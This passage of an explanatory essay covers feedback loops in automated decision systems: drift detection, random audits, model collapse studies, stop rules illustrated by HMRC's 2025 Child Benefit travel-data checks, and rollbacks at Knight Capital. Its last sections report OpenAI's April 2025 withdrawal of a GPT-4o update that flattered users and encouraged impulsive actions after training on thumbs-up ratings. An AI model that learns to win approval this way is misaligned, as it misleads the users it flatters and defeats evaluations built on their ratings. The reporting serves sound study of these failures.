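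The test also assumes that outcomes are already known and reliably recorded, and that flags affect reviewers the same way in every type of case. If seeing a flag made reviewers harsher on irregular wages and more lenient on salaries, the two effects could cancel out, and the agency would wrongly conclude that flags had no influence.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

Organisations often monitor incoming data for drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives. Ordinary drift detectors raise the same alarm whether the model or something else caused the change. Hardt's estimate from three successive models has a similar weakness, because a change among the claimants can distort it.

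Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, compared two ordinary drift detectors on simulated data in which a model's predictions made some cases more common. ADWIN detected all but the weakest feedback when it ran alongside a simple threshold model. DDM, which looks for a rise in the model's error rate, failed every time because the feedback had made the cases easier to predict. Monitoring for a rising error rate is therefore a poor way to detect self-fulfilling predictions.

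The CheckerBoard method replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides a variable such as income into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. If the number of cases in each band rises and falls with the swaps, the predictions are probably causing the changes.

CheckerBoard assumes that no outside change follows the same schedule as the swaps. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of simulations without feedback, and it failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. The researchers added the feedback to all their data artificially, so CheckerBoard's performance on a real loop is unknown. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions. A few of these might be acceptable on a video site, but they would be hard to justify at a benefits agency, which would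 have to refuse eligible people on a schedule based on their income band.

Timing is a more basic problem, because a feedback loop that has settled no longer causes drift. In the example of claimants with irregular wages, a drift detector installed after the predictions had settled would detect no change, even though the predictions were far too high. To discover the error, the agency needs cases that someone has judged independently of the model.

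### Random audits and weighting

A random audit checks cases chosen by chance, regardless of the system's output. If the agency picks 1,000 of its 94,000 unflagged claims at random and investigates each properly, it should find about 21 that are ineligible. Each audited claim represents 94 claims, so the estimate of missed cases is about 2,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 840 in either direction. Halving that margin would take about 4,000 audits.

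The agency can sample its flagged claims more heavily, because there are fewer of them and more of their labels are wrong. The table shows the average result if auditors make no mistakes.

| Claims, by what happened | Number | Audited | Claims each audit stands for | Ineligible claims found | Estimated ineligible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 94,000 | 1,000 | 94 | 21.3 | 2,000 |
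| Flagged and suspended | 4,380 | 200 | 21.9 | 123.3 | 2,700 |
| Flagged and cleared | 1,620 | 100 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,300 | | 163.1 | 5,000 |

The weights are essential because the audit deliberately over-represents flagged claims. About 12.5% of the audited claims are ineligible, compared with 5% of all claims. Weighting each result by the number of claims it represents recovers the true total of 5,000.

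Engineers can use the same weights in training, so that an audited unflagged claim counts 94 times and an audited suspended one about 22 times. This works only if every kind of claim has some chance of an audit, just as the corrected patrol model needed some patrols in every district. Large weights also make the new model depend heavily on a few cases. The 21 missed claims would represent about 2,000, and a clerical error in one of them would count as 94 errors.

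Auditors' mistakes matter most where ineligible claims are rare. If auditors wrongly judged 1% of the 979 eligible claims in the unflagged sample to be ineligible, they would add about ten false cases to the 21 real ones, and the estimate would rise from 2,000 to about 2,900. Auditors should therefore have an hour per claim, which ordinary reviewers don't get, and a second person should confirm every claim they find ineligible. At an hour each, 1,300 audits take almost as long as a year of 15-minute reviews.

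### Who bears the cost of randomness

Nearly all the claimants in the unflagged sample are eligible, and they would have to find payslips and answer questions just for the agency's statistics. The agency can keep this burden small by getting records from employers itself and continuing to pay them during the audit. Suspending claimants' payments until the audit ended would cause the harm that the agency was trying to measure.

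A lender that wants to learn whether the applicants it refuses would repay has to approve some of them at random. The lender bears most of the cost if they don't repay, but a borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. Keeping the loans small limits the harm to both. Randomly refusing people who would otherwise get a loan is harder to justify, because they lose the loan so that the lender can learn.

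Patients may die if a hospital withholds treatment at random. Such a trial is defensible only if doctors do not know whether the treatment helps, patients have agreed to take part, and an independent committee can stop the trial early. Giving ECMO to some randomly chosen patients below the hospital's 10% threshold would supply the missing evidence about them, but it would be wrong while a patient with a better chance was waiting for the same machine.

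Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that machine learning may be inappropriate when the effects of predictions are subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect those effects. Ruling it out would be excessive for a model that orders a reading list, but seems right for one that decides who loses treatment, because nobody could find out whether the model was making its own predictions come true.

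### Other remedies and how they fail

Engineers can leave labels that the model influenced out of the training data, but the agency cannot leave out all of them. If it removed the 6,000 labels from flagged claims, the remaining 94,000 labels would all be "eligible", and the new model would learn that everyone is eligible. If it removed only the confirmed flags, it would still lose nearly all its examples of ineligible claims. Leaving labels out works better where people decide many cases without the model, as in a bank where only some branches use it. Even then, the remaining cases must resemble the removed ones.

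Pausing retraining stops predictions from rising round after round. For claimants with irregular wages, the first model would continue to predict the correct 2%. If the true share rose to 3%, the frozen model would still predict 2%. Meanwhile, influenced labels would keep accumulating in the files, and the next model would be trained on all of them when retraining resumed. A pause is therefore useful mainly because it gives time to audit, and it does nothing for people whose lives the current model's decisions have already changed.

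The agency could also keep a fixed set of independently judged cases, such as the 1,300 audited claims, out of the training data and test every new model on it. A model that had learned to treat double payments as suspicious might score very well against the agency's files but would do badly on eligible claimants in this set.

The set would slowly lose its value as benefit rules and payroll systems changed. If engineers tested 50 versions of a model on it and kept the one with the best result, they would be choosing partly for luck on those particular claims. Replacing some cases every year reduces both problems but makes scores from different years harder to compare. In a hospital, a fixed set records outcomes under the treatment policy of its time, so it cannot show how the same patients would have fared under a new policy.

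### Models trained partly on their own outputs

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how much independent data a feedback loop needs when a model labels some of its own training data. They assume that engineers first train a model on examples labelled by people. In each later round, the engineers add *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model, then retrain on everything. Human labels always come from the original distribution, and the model does not affect which cases appear.

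The important quantity is δ, the amount by which a model's outputs can be more biased than its training data. Bias here means a difference from the original data in some overall figure, such as the share of doctors labelled as women. If 80% of new labels come from the model, the bias *B* in the training data settles when

*B* = 0.8 × (*B* + δ)

which gives *B* = 4δ. The model adds another δ, so its outputs are off by 5δ. In general, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow, provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does.

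They call a training method consistently calibrated if δ is small, which is not the same as having calibrated scores. In their example, a set of pictures shows healthcare workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset has a larger share of nurses. If the model instead chose "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, the proportions would stay the same.

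The experimental results mostly fit this reasoning. In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, while its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. The second experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The initial model already labelled 90% as women, so δ was large, and after 16 rounds the share had risen to 97%. Even when people supplied half of the new labels, the share reached 95%.

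In the third experiment, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the program drew words at random according to their probability, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely wording, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the theoretical limit, probably because this method had no guarantee of calibration. Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, brought the final average down to 0.8. But few developers would want this remedy, because it also made the model far worse at predicting new text.

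If the files list 56% of claimants with double payments as ineligible, suspending a random 56% of them would preserve the proportion, but deciding people's cases at random is indefensible. The agency has to increase *m* instead. Only its audits count towards *m*, because its reviewers have seen the flags. With 1,300 audits among 100,000 new labels, (*m* + *k*)/*m* is about 77, so a δ of half a percentage point could grow to as much as 38 points. The audits therefore need extra weight in training.

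### The dispute over training on generated data

The same question arises on a larger scale for programs that generate text or images, because their output appears on the web, where developers collect training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that successive models would represent the original data less and less accurately, a process they called model collapse.

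When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If a phrase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each example, a set of 10,000 generated examples will lack it 37% of the time. A model trained only on that set never sees the phrase, and neither do its successors. Shumailov and colleagues showed that, with a fixed sample size and no original data, this process eventually removes all variety. They also trained a series of small language models, each on its predecessor's output, and performance got worse. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

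Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse came from throwing the old data away. They trained language models on short stories, then in each round either replaced the stories with generated ones or added generated ones to them. Replacing the stories raised the error on held-out stories, while adding to them left it the same or lower. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when fully generated datasets grew at the same rate. For image models, error still rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

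Part of the disagreement was about the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider total collapse unlikely, since developers do not delete all their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment of it is not independent.

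Later proofs support the distinction between replacing and accumulating data. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that in linear regression, error grows without limit when data is replaced but almost surely stays bounded when data accumulates. However, in the simple estimation problem that *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses, accumulation without new real data eventually makes the error rise, to at most about 2.6 times its starting value.

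Web data also contains new human writing, mixed with generated text that is not marked as such. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study this situation for a model that estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Each round adds a batch of data to the pool, and the new real data in that batch makes up some share of the whole pool. The estimates approach the true values if and only if the sum of these shares grows without limit as the rounds continue.

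If batches are equal in size, the tenth batch is about a tenth of the pool and the hundredth about a hundredth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does 1% of it, so any fixed fraction of real data in each batch eventually removes the error. If that fraction shrank at the same rate as each batch's share of the pool, the real data's shares would fall like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, their sum would be finite, and some error would always remain.

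Convergence can take a very long time, however. If less than half of each batch is generated, the average converges as fast as it would with real data alone, and the total number of rounds has to roughly double to halve the squared error. If 90% is generated, the total has to grow about 32-fold under their model. Identifying generated data therefore helps even where collapse is impossible in theory.

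The largest practical test is more reassuring about some kinds of generated text than others. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study led from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models. When data was plentiful, models trained on one-third web text rephrased by another model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on newly generated "textbooks" gave clearly worse results. But each model trained on generated data only once, so the study does not show what happens over many rounds.

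On this evidence, a developer that keeps its old data and keeps adding human writing has little reason to fear total collapse. The evidence does not show how well rare cases survive, and the studies assume or set the share of new web text that is human rather than measure it. More real data also costs money, and *Position* (2026), a paper on low-resource communities, objects that this remedy is available only to those who can pay for it.

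Decision systems are more vulnerable because they select their own data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that if a filter keeps only the examples closest to a target, variety disappears even when data accumulates, though more slowly than when new data replaces old. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines systems that first choose which variables to use and then fit a model. Accumulating data protects these systems only if they keep the variables that matter and the model fitting meets the usual conditions for limited error. If the agency's software had dropped "length of pay period" as unimportant, it could not have learned about double payments from another 100,000 claims.

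Exchanging data with other organisations can also bring in a feedback loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a model that trains on plenty of natural data and also on the output of models that learn only from one another. Results for a single model do not apply to this case, so a large share of natural data may not be enough to protect it. If the agency bought fraud labels from a neighbouring agency, it would need to know whether a person had checked them or another model had produced them.

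## Deciding when to stop the system

An agency can learn how often its decisions and reviewers are wrong by auditing and testing them, but it still has to decide how many errors are too many. It should decide this before launch, because once a system is running, its managers have savings to report and staff assigned to it, and they can dismiss almost any error rate as a temporary startup problem. A stop rule commits the agency in advance to halting or restricting the system when a chosen measure crosses a set threshold.

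The table gives a stop rule for the invented agency, which expects 38% of its suspensions to be wrong even after review.

| What the rule fixes | The invented agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of suspensions that a blind second review finds wrong |
| Threshold | 45% |
| Sample | 200 suspensions a quarter, chosen at random on the day they take effect |
| Who may stop the system | The head of audit, without the consent of the team that runs the model |
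| Cases in progress | Payments resume until somebody has decided the claim again |

The agency could weaken the rule at any of these points. If it measured the money saved by suspensions, wrong suspensions would improve the figure as much as right ones. If it set the threshold at 39%, chance alone would stop the system in about two quarters out of five, and managers would soon stop taking the rule seriously. The agency could also easily forget to say what happens to cases in progress, and switching off the model would not lift existing suspensions.

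### Full stop, narrower scope or manual decisions

When the measure crosses the line, the agency can stop suspending people, exclude the kinds of claim that are going wrong, or have staff choose and decide cases without the model. (It can also reinstall an earlier version of the model if that version worked better.) The table compares the choices over an average month, using the earlier catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10%. It assumes that staff working without the model spend an hour on each claim and make no mistakes.

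| Invented agency, per month | Wrong suspensions | Ineligible claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 140 | 192 |
| Full stop | 0 | 417 |
| Narrower scope: no suspensions over double payments | 117 | 192 |
| Manual decisions: staff investigate 125 claims chosen at random | 0 | 411 |

Narrowing the scope does no harm here, because everyone with a double payment was eligible, but it prevents only a sixth of the wrong suspensions. It also requires the agency to know what is going wrong. Manual decisions are nearly the same as a full stop, because staff can't quickly tell which 5% of claims are ineligible. They make more sense for an employer with 40 job applications, because someone could read them all.

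An agency that doesn't yet know the cause should probably stop the whole system first and narrow the stop later. Stopping it for a month would let through 225 more ineligible claims, but the agency can try to recover that money. Leaving it running would cut off another 140 people who are entitled to their payments.

### HMRC's search for families who had moved abroad

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), expanded a fraud check in 2025 with no single senior official in charge of it. The check looked for families who had moved abroad but were still receiving Child Benefit, which HMRC pays to about 6.9 million families. Most parents don't have to confirm that they are still eligible until the child turns 16, so wrong payments can continue for years if a family leaves without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026),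 an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used airline records to try to find these families.

In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which identified those whose flights suggested they had been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed a few obvious exceptions and investigated the remaining 4,183 matches. Experienced staff first searched tax records for signs that the person still worked in the UK, and dropped 527 cases on that evidence. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It confirmed 2,245 as ineligible, which is 61% of the people it suspended and 54% of the matches it investigated.

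Three things changed before the rollout began in August 2025. HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that nobody at HMRC had planned or noticed before the launch. The number of matches had looked normal, so it did not reveal the change.

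Without the early employment check, HMRC relied more on travel data that it knew to be incomplete. The data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that one woman lost her payments over a flight she had missed because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so families who flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border.

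HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend. But those staff no longer had the evidence most likely to change their minds, so returning to manual decisions would have achieved little.

### How the problems came to light

Claimants had no warning, because the letter asking for evidence also told them that their payments had stopped. HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until mid-September and then increased the number steeply. Around mid-October, calls from claimants, complaints from MPs and press reports made the problem obvious. In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened another 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants.

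The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. HMRC brought back a simpler employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave them four more weeks to send evidence.

Stopping new enquiries did not by itself help people whose payments HMRC had already suspended. At the end of October 2025, 20,800 enquiries were still open, and about 11,900 of those claimants later proved to be eligible, according to figures in a letter of 2 September 2026 from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

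HMRC could have decided before launch that if it stopped the system, it would restore payments in all open cases. The 11,900 would have had their income back immediately, but about 8,700 ineligible claimants would also have received money for longer. Paying those ineligible claimants £27.05 a week, the 2026–27 rate for a first child, would have cost about £0.9 million every four weeks. HMRC puts its savings from the whole rollout at £60 million.

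### A stop rule worked on the pilot's result

HMRC could have based a stop rule on its own pilot. Suppose it had chosen 200 of the first new cases at random and followed each one until it closed. If the rollout was as accurate as the pilot, about 108 of the 200 claimants would be ineligible, with a standard error of

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

If the threshold were two standard errors below the pilot's 54%, it would be 47%, and HMRC would stop if it confirmed fewer than 94 people as ineligible. A rollout as accurate as the pilot would fall below that line by chance about 2% of the time. The National Audit Office calculates that the real rollout confirmed 38% of matches as ineligible, counting the people whom the later employment check cleared. A rollout with this rate would fail the test more than 99% of the time. With only 50 cases, the threshold would have to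 drop to 40%, and the same rollout would pass more than two times in five.

HMRC had just enough time for such a test. It opened about 650 enquiries in the first two weeks and gave claimants a month to reply, so the deadlines for those replies would have passed by about 10 September, days before the number of enquiries rose. Many cases would have taken longer, so the rule should also have barred HMRC from expanding until all 200 had closed. Waiting four weeks would have cost about £0.9 million, about as much as restoring payments in the open cases.

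The real gap may have been smaller than 16 points. HMRC attributes the difference between the pilot and the rollout to the telephone confirmations, and the National Audit Office agrees that these probably made eligibility easier to prove. But HMRC introduced them only at the end of October, so cases sampled in September would have been judged by the stricter standard. If half of the gap came from the easier standard, the true rate was 46%, and the 200-case test would have detected the remaining gap only about 58% of the time. A sample of 800, with a threshold of 50.5%, would almost certainly have detected it.

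HMRC could have had an earlier indication if it had run the missing employment check on the 200 cases, since the check requires no reply from anyone. That check cleared 13% of matches in the pilot, and the simpler version cleared 22% in the rollout, or about 45 people in 200 instead of 25. Part of this difference arose because the simpler version was more lenient.

An overall rate can hide a group for whom the system hardly works. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated in the rollout, 744 were eligible. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the HMRC official Jonathan Athow suggested that the pilot had missed this because it probably included only about 140 cases there. That explanation is weak, because if those cases resembled the later ones, about 14 would have been ineligible, compared with 76 at the pilot's average rate. A separate check of Northern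 Ireland would have shown the difference.

A threshold based on the pilot also assumes that the pilot's results were acceptable. In the pilot, 1,411 of the people whose payments HMRC suspended, or 39%, were eligible. HMRC expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden, and it took the high share of ineligible claims as confirming that immediate suspension was justified. An agency that counted a month without income as a serious harm might have started giving people time to reply before expanding the programme.

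### Why the first cases to close mislead

The 200 cases must be a random sample of the cases opened. A random sample of closed cases would give a very different answer, as the monthly figures from Marks show.

| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% | 12,000 |
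| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 (to 27 July) | 23,700 | 39% | 100 |

Eligible parents had lost money and so had reason to answer quickly, and HMRC could clear many of them from tax records alone. Someone who has moved abroad may never answer, so the case stays open until the deadlines run out. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 93% of the cases it eventually found eligible but only 10% of those it found ineligible. At those rates, even if the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot, only 11% of the cases closed by then would have been found ineligible.

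Such figures are easy to misread, as the Treasury Committee's hearing in January 2026 shows. Marks reported that HMRC had so far confirmed just under 5% of the whole group as ineligible, with 5,600 enquiries still open. The committee's chair took this to mean that only 5% of the claims were fraudulent. Marks replied that the rate would probably settle between 30% and 50%, and it later did.

He could give such a wide range without committing HMRC to anything. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an internal HMRC document contained a forecast of 64%. Without a threshold set in advance, a final rate of 39% could count as a failure or a success, depending on which forecast was used.

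### Calls as an earlier signal

People who wrongly lose money may call within days, long before their cases close. In the week beginning 15 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries. This rose to 8% the next week, 13% the week after and 19% by early November. The table shows how many suspensions HMRC would have avoided by stopping at three different points.

| HMRC stops at the end of the week beginning | What it could have known | Enquiries already opened | Suspensions avoided |
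|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Results from a random sample, if the cases had closed on time | 1,999 | 21,795 |
| 29 September | Calls had reached 13% of open enquiries | 9,564 | 14,230 |
| 13 October | Calls, MPs and the press had made the problem obvious | 18,187 | 5,607 |

The right threshold for calls is easy to pick in hindsight. Calls had also reached 10% in August, when there were fewer than 900 open enquiries, and HMRC expected more calls as it expanded. Ineligible people may call, and some eligible people never will. It is therefore better to use a rise in calls as a reason to pause new suspensions and quickly check a random sample than as an estimate of the error rate.

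Formal complaints were a much poorer signal. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not increased, so an agency that waited for complaints would not have noticed the problem. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. A parent who needs the money next week will phone or send in the documents before making a formal complaint. Appeals, which are also evidence of error, come even later.

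### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

Published figures for eligible claimants who lost their payments range from "over 8,000" to more than 17,000. They differ in date and in what they include.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Claimants whom HMRC reported as eligible, before it corrected its records |
| About 13,700 | 13 March 2026 | Claimants confirmed as eligible, after the correction |
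| Over 8,000 | Published June 2026 | Apparently the 8,829 whom HMRC had confirmed as eligible through an enquiry by April, without the 5,327 cleared by employment checks |
| About 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | All claimants confirmed as eligible |

The first figure was too high because HMRC had included cases that it assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's March letter. The corrected number for the end of December is 12,800. A National Audit Office press release gives "over 8,000", which is too low as a count of people affected because it leaves out those who lost their payments but were cleared by the employment check. Adding them gives 14,156, which is close to the best available figure, 14,400 from July. Some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible, because HMRC had accepted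 weaker evidence from them.

### The restart in 2026

HMRC resumed in March 2026 with a narrower scope and a slower process. It checks employment records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flight data, and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. At first HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team reviewed how staff handled each one.

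By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible. Marks presents this as a sign that the exercise is working, since the rate in the first rollout was 39%. But the new figure excludes people whom the employment check removes at the start. Excluding them from the first rollout would have raised its rate to about 49%, so the new figure shows no clear improvement beyond the return of that check. Excluding every claimant in Northern Ireland would have raised the first rollout's rate only from 39% to 40%, although it would have spared 744 eligible people.

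The 650 closed cases are again only those that closed first, so they may not be representative. This time the bias could be in either direction, because eligible parents who are still being paid have less reason to reply quickly. HMRC has nevertheless moved the exercise into normal operation.

Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel, with a safeguard for absences before the claim began. An unplanned extension of that period was one of the three changes in 2025, so HMRC should test a new random sample before it uses the longer period to open thousands of cases. The September letter doesn't give an error rate at which HMRC would stop again.

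## Returning to an earlier version of the model or software

A stop rule can leave an organisation without its system for weeks. If a new version introduced the fault, the organisation may be able to reinstall the previous one and keep working while it looks for the cause. This helps only if the earlier version is complete, can process current data and was itself safe.

### What a rollback needs

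To return to last year's model, the invented agency would need more than a saved copy of it.

| What the agency should store with each version | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The training files as they were at the time | Engineers cannot rebuild the model or check whether it learned from the same bad records |
| The threshold | Last year's model gave lower scores and used a threshold of 0.60; at this year's 0.75, it misses most of the claims it used to flag |
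| Settings and supporting programs | The old model fails to start, or treats a missing payslip as zero income |
| Definitions of the input data | The payroll report now gives weekly income where the old model expects monthly income, so nearly every claim form seems to contradict it |

The old training files contain personal data, so the agency can't keep them forever. Once it deletes them, it can still reinstall the model version trained on them but can no longer rebuild it.

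The agency also needs to check that the stored version still works. Each month, engineers could run it on the previous month's 8,300 or so claims without acting on the results. If it used to flag about 500 claims a month and now flags 4,000, the incoming data has changed. A normal count is weaker evidence that the version works, since HMRC's number of matches looked normal despite the unplanned change to its search. The engineers should therefore also run the stored version on the audited claims, for which the agency knows the right answers.

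To rehearse a rollback, staff switch a test copy of the system to the old version, time the change and check which version is running on every server. They also have to put everything back afterwards. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against a stockbroking firm, describes a disaster recovery test that Knight ran one weekend in October 2011. When trading began on Monday, one desk was still using the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

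The agency must name a person who can order the rollback, and a deputy for when that person is away. Neither should need approval from the team that built the new version. If no earlier version has passed the checks, the person or deputy should stop the system instead.

### Releasing a new version gradually

A rollback is easier when few people have depended on the new version. An agency can arrange this by running the new version beside the old one. Both score every claim, but the agency acts only on the old version's flags.

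Suppose the old and new versions each flag 6,000 claims a year, and 5,000 of these are the same. To compare the versions, investigators need to examine only the 2,000 claims that only one version flags. If 30% of the 1,000 claims flagged only by the old version are ineligible, and 45% of the 1,000 flagged only by the new version are ineligible, the new version would find 150 more ineligible claims a year and wrongly flag 150 fewer eligible people.

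The silent version must not be able to suspend payments or send letters, so the test can't show how reviewers will respond to the new flags or how the flags will change what claimants do.

A staged release can show this, because the new version decides some real cases. To limit the damage from a serious fault, the agency might give it a random 5% of claims for three months and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. That stage would produce only about 55 suspensions. If 38% of suspensions are normally wrong, an estimate from 55 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it would reveal only gross faults. The agency would need a larger stage to measure the error rate. At 25% of claims, there would be about 274 suspensions in a quarter and a margin of about 6 points.

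After the full release, the agency can keep the old version running in the background for a few months so that it knows every day whether a rollback would work.

### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

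Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check. Staging the installation gave little protection, because all the servers began receiving flagged orders on the same day, when the programme started.

On 1 August, seven servers processed these orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. This old function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending new orders for trades that were already complete.

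Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the old function started there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

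The old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. It must have looked safe to return to, because it had presumably caused no trouble in July. Knight reverted the code but not the orders, which recreated on seven servers the combination of old code and flagged orders that was already failing on the eighth. People planning a rollback therefore have to list everything that changed along with the software, such as a data format or a marker on incoming cases, and check whether the old version can handle it.

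Disconnecting the router would have been safer than changing it, but Knight had no procedure setting out when staff should do so. Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that either a second check of the installation or proper monitoring of the emails could have prevented the loss.

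### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a new version of its GPT-4o model because it was too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

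OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the update had a problem, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which was faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that chief executive Sam Altman promised it to paying users for later on Tuesday.

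The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. According to the second, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. If that is right, restoring the whole earlier version was wiser than removing only the ratings reward, because nobody had tested the other changes without it.

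Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response.

The trial with users was a form of staged release, but it was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The agency would make a similar mistake if it trained a new model on reviewers' decisions and then tested it against those same decisions. The expert testers' unease was vaguer, but it was a different kind of evidence.

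OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, could block a launch even when the quantitative results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some new versions to volunteers first. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments in the week of the failure, so they do not show whether the changes worked.

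### How a restored model relearns the fault

A rollback removes the faulty version but leaves the records that version produced. Suppose the invented agency restores last year's model in June because that model doesn't react to double payroll payments. The year's files still list 280 of the 500 eligible claimants with such payments as ineligible, so when engineers retrain the model on those files in January, the fault comes back.

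Users' ratings of the flattering version of GPT-4o could have a similar effect if OpenAI used them in later training. Neither account mentions what the company did with them.

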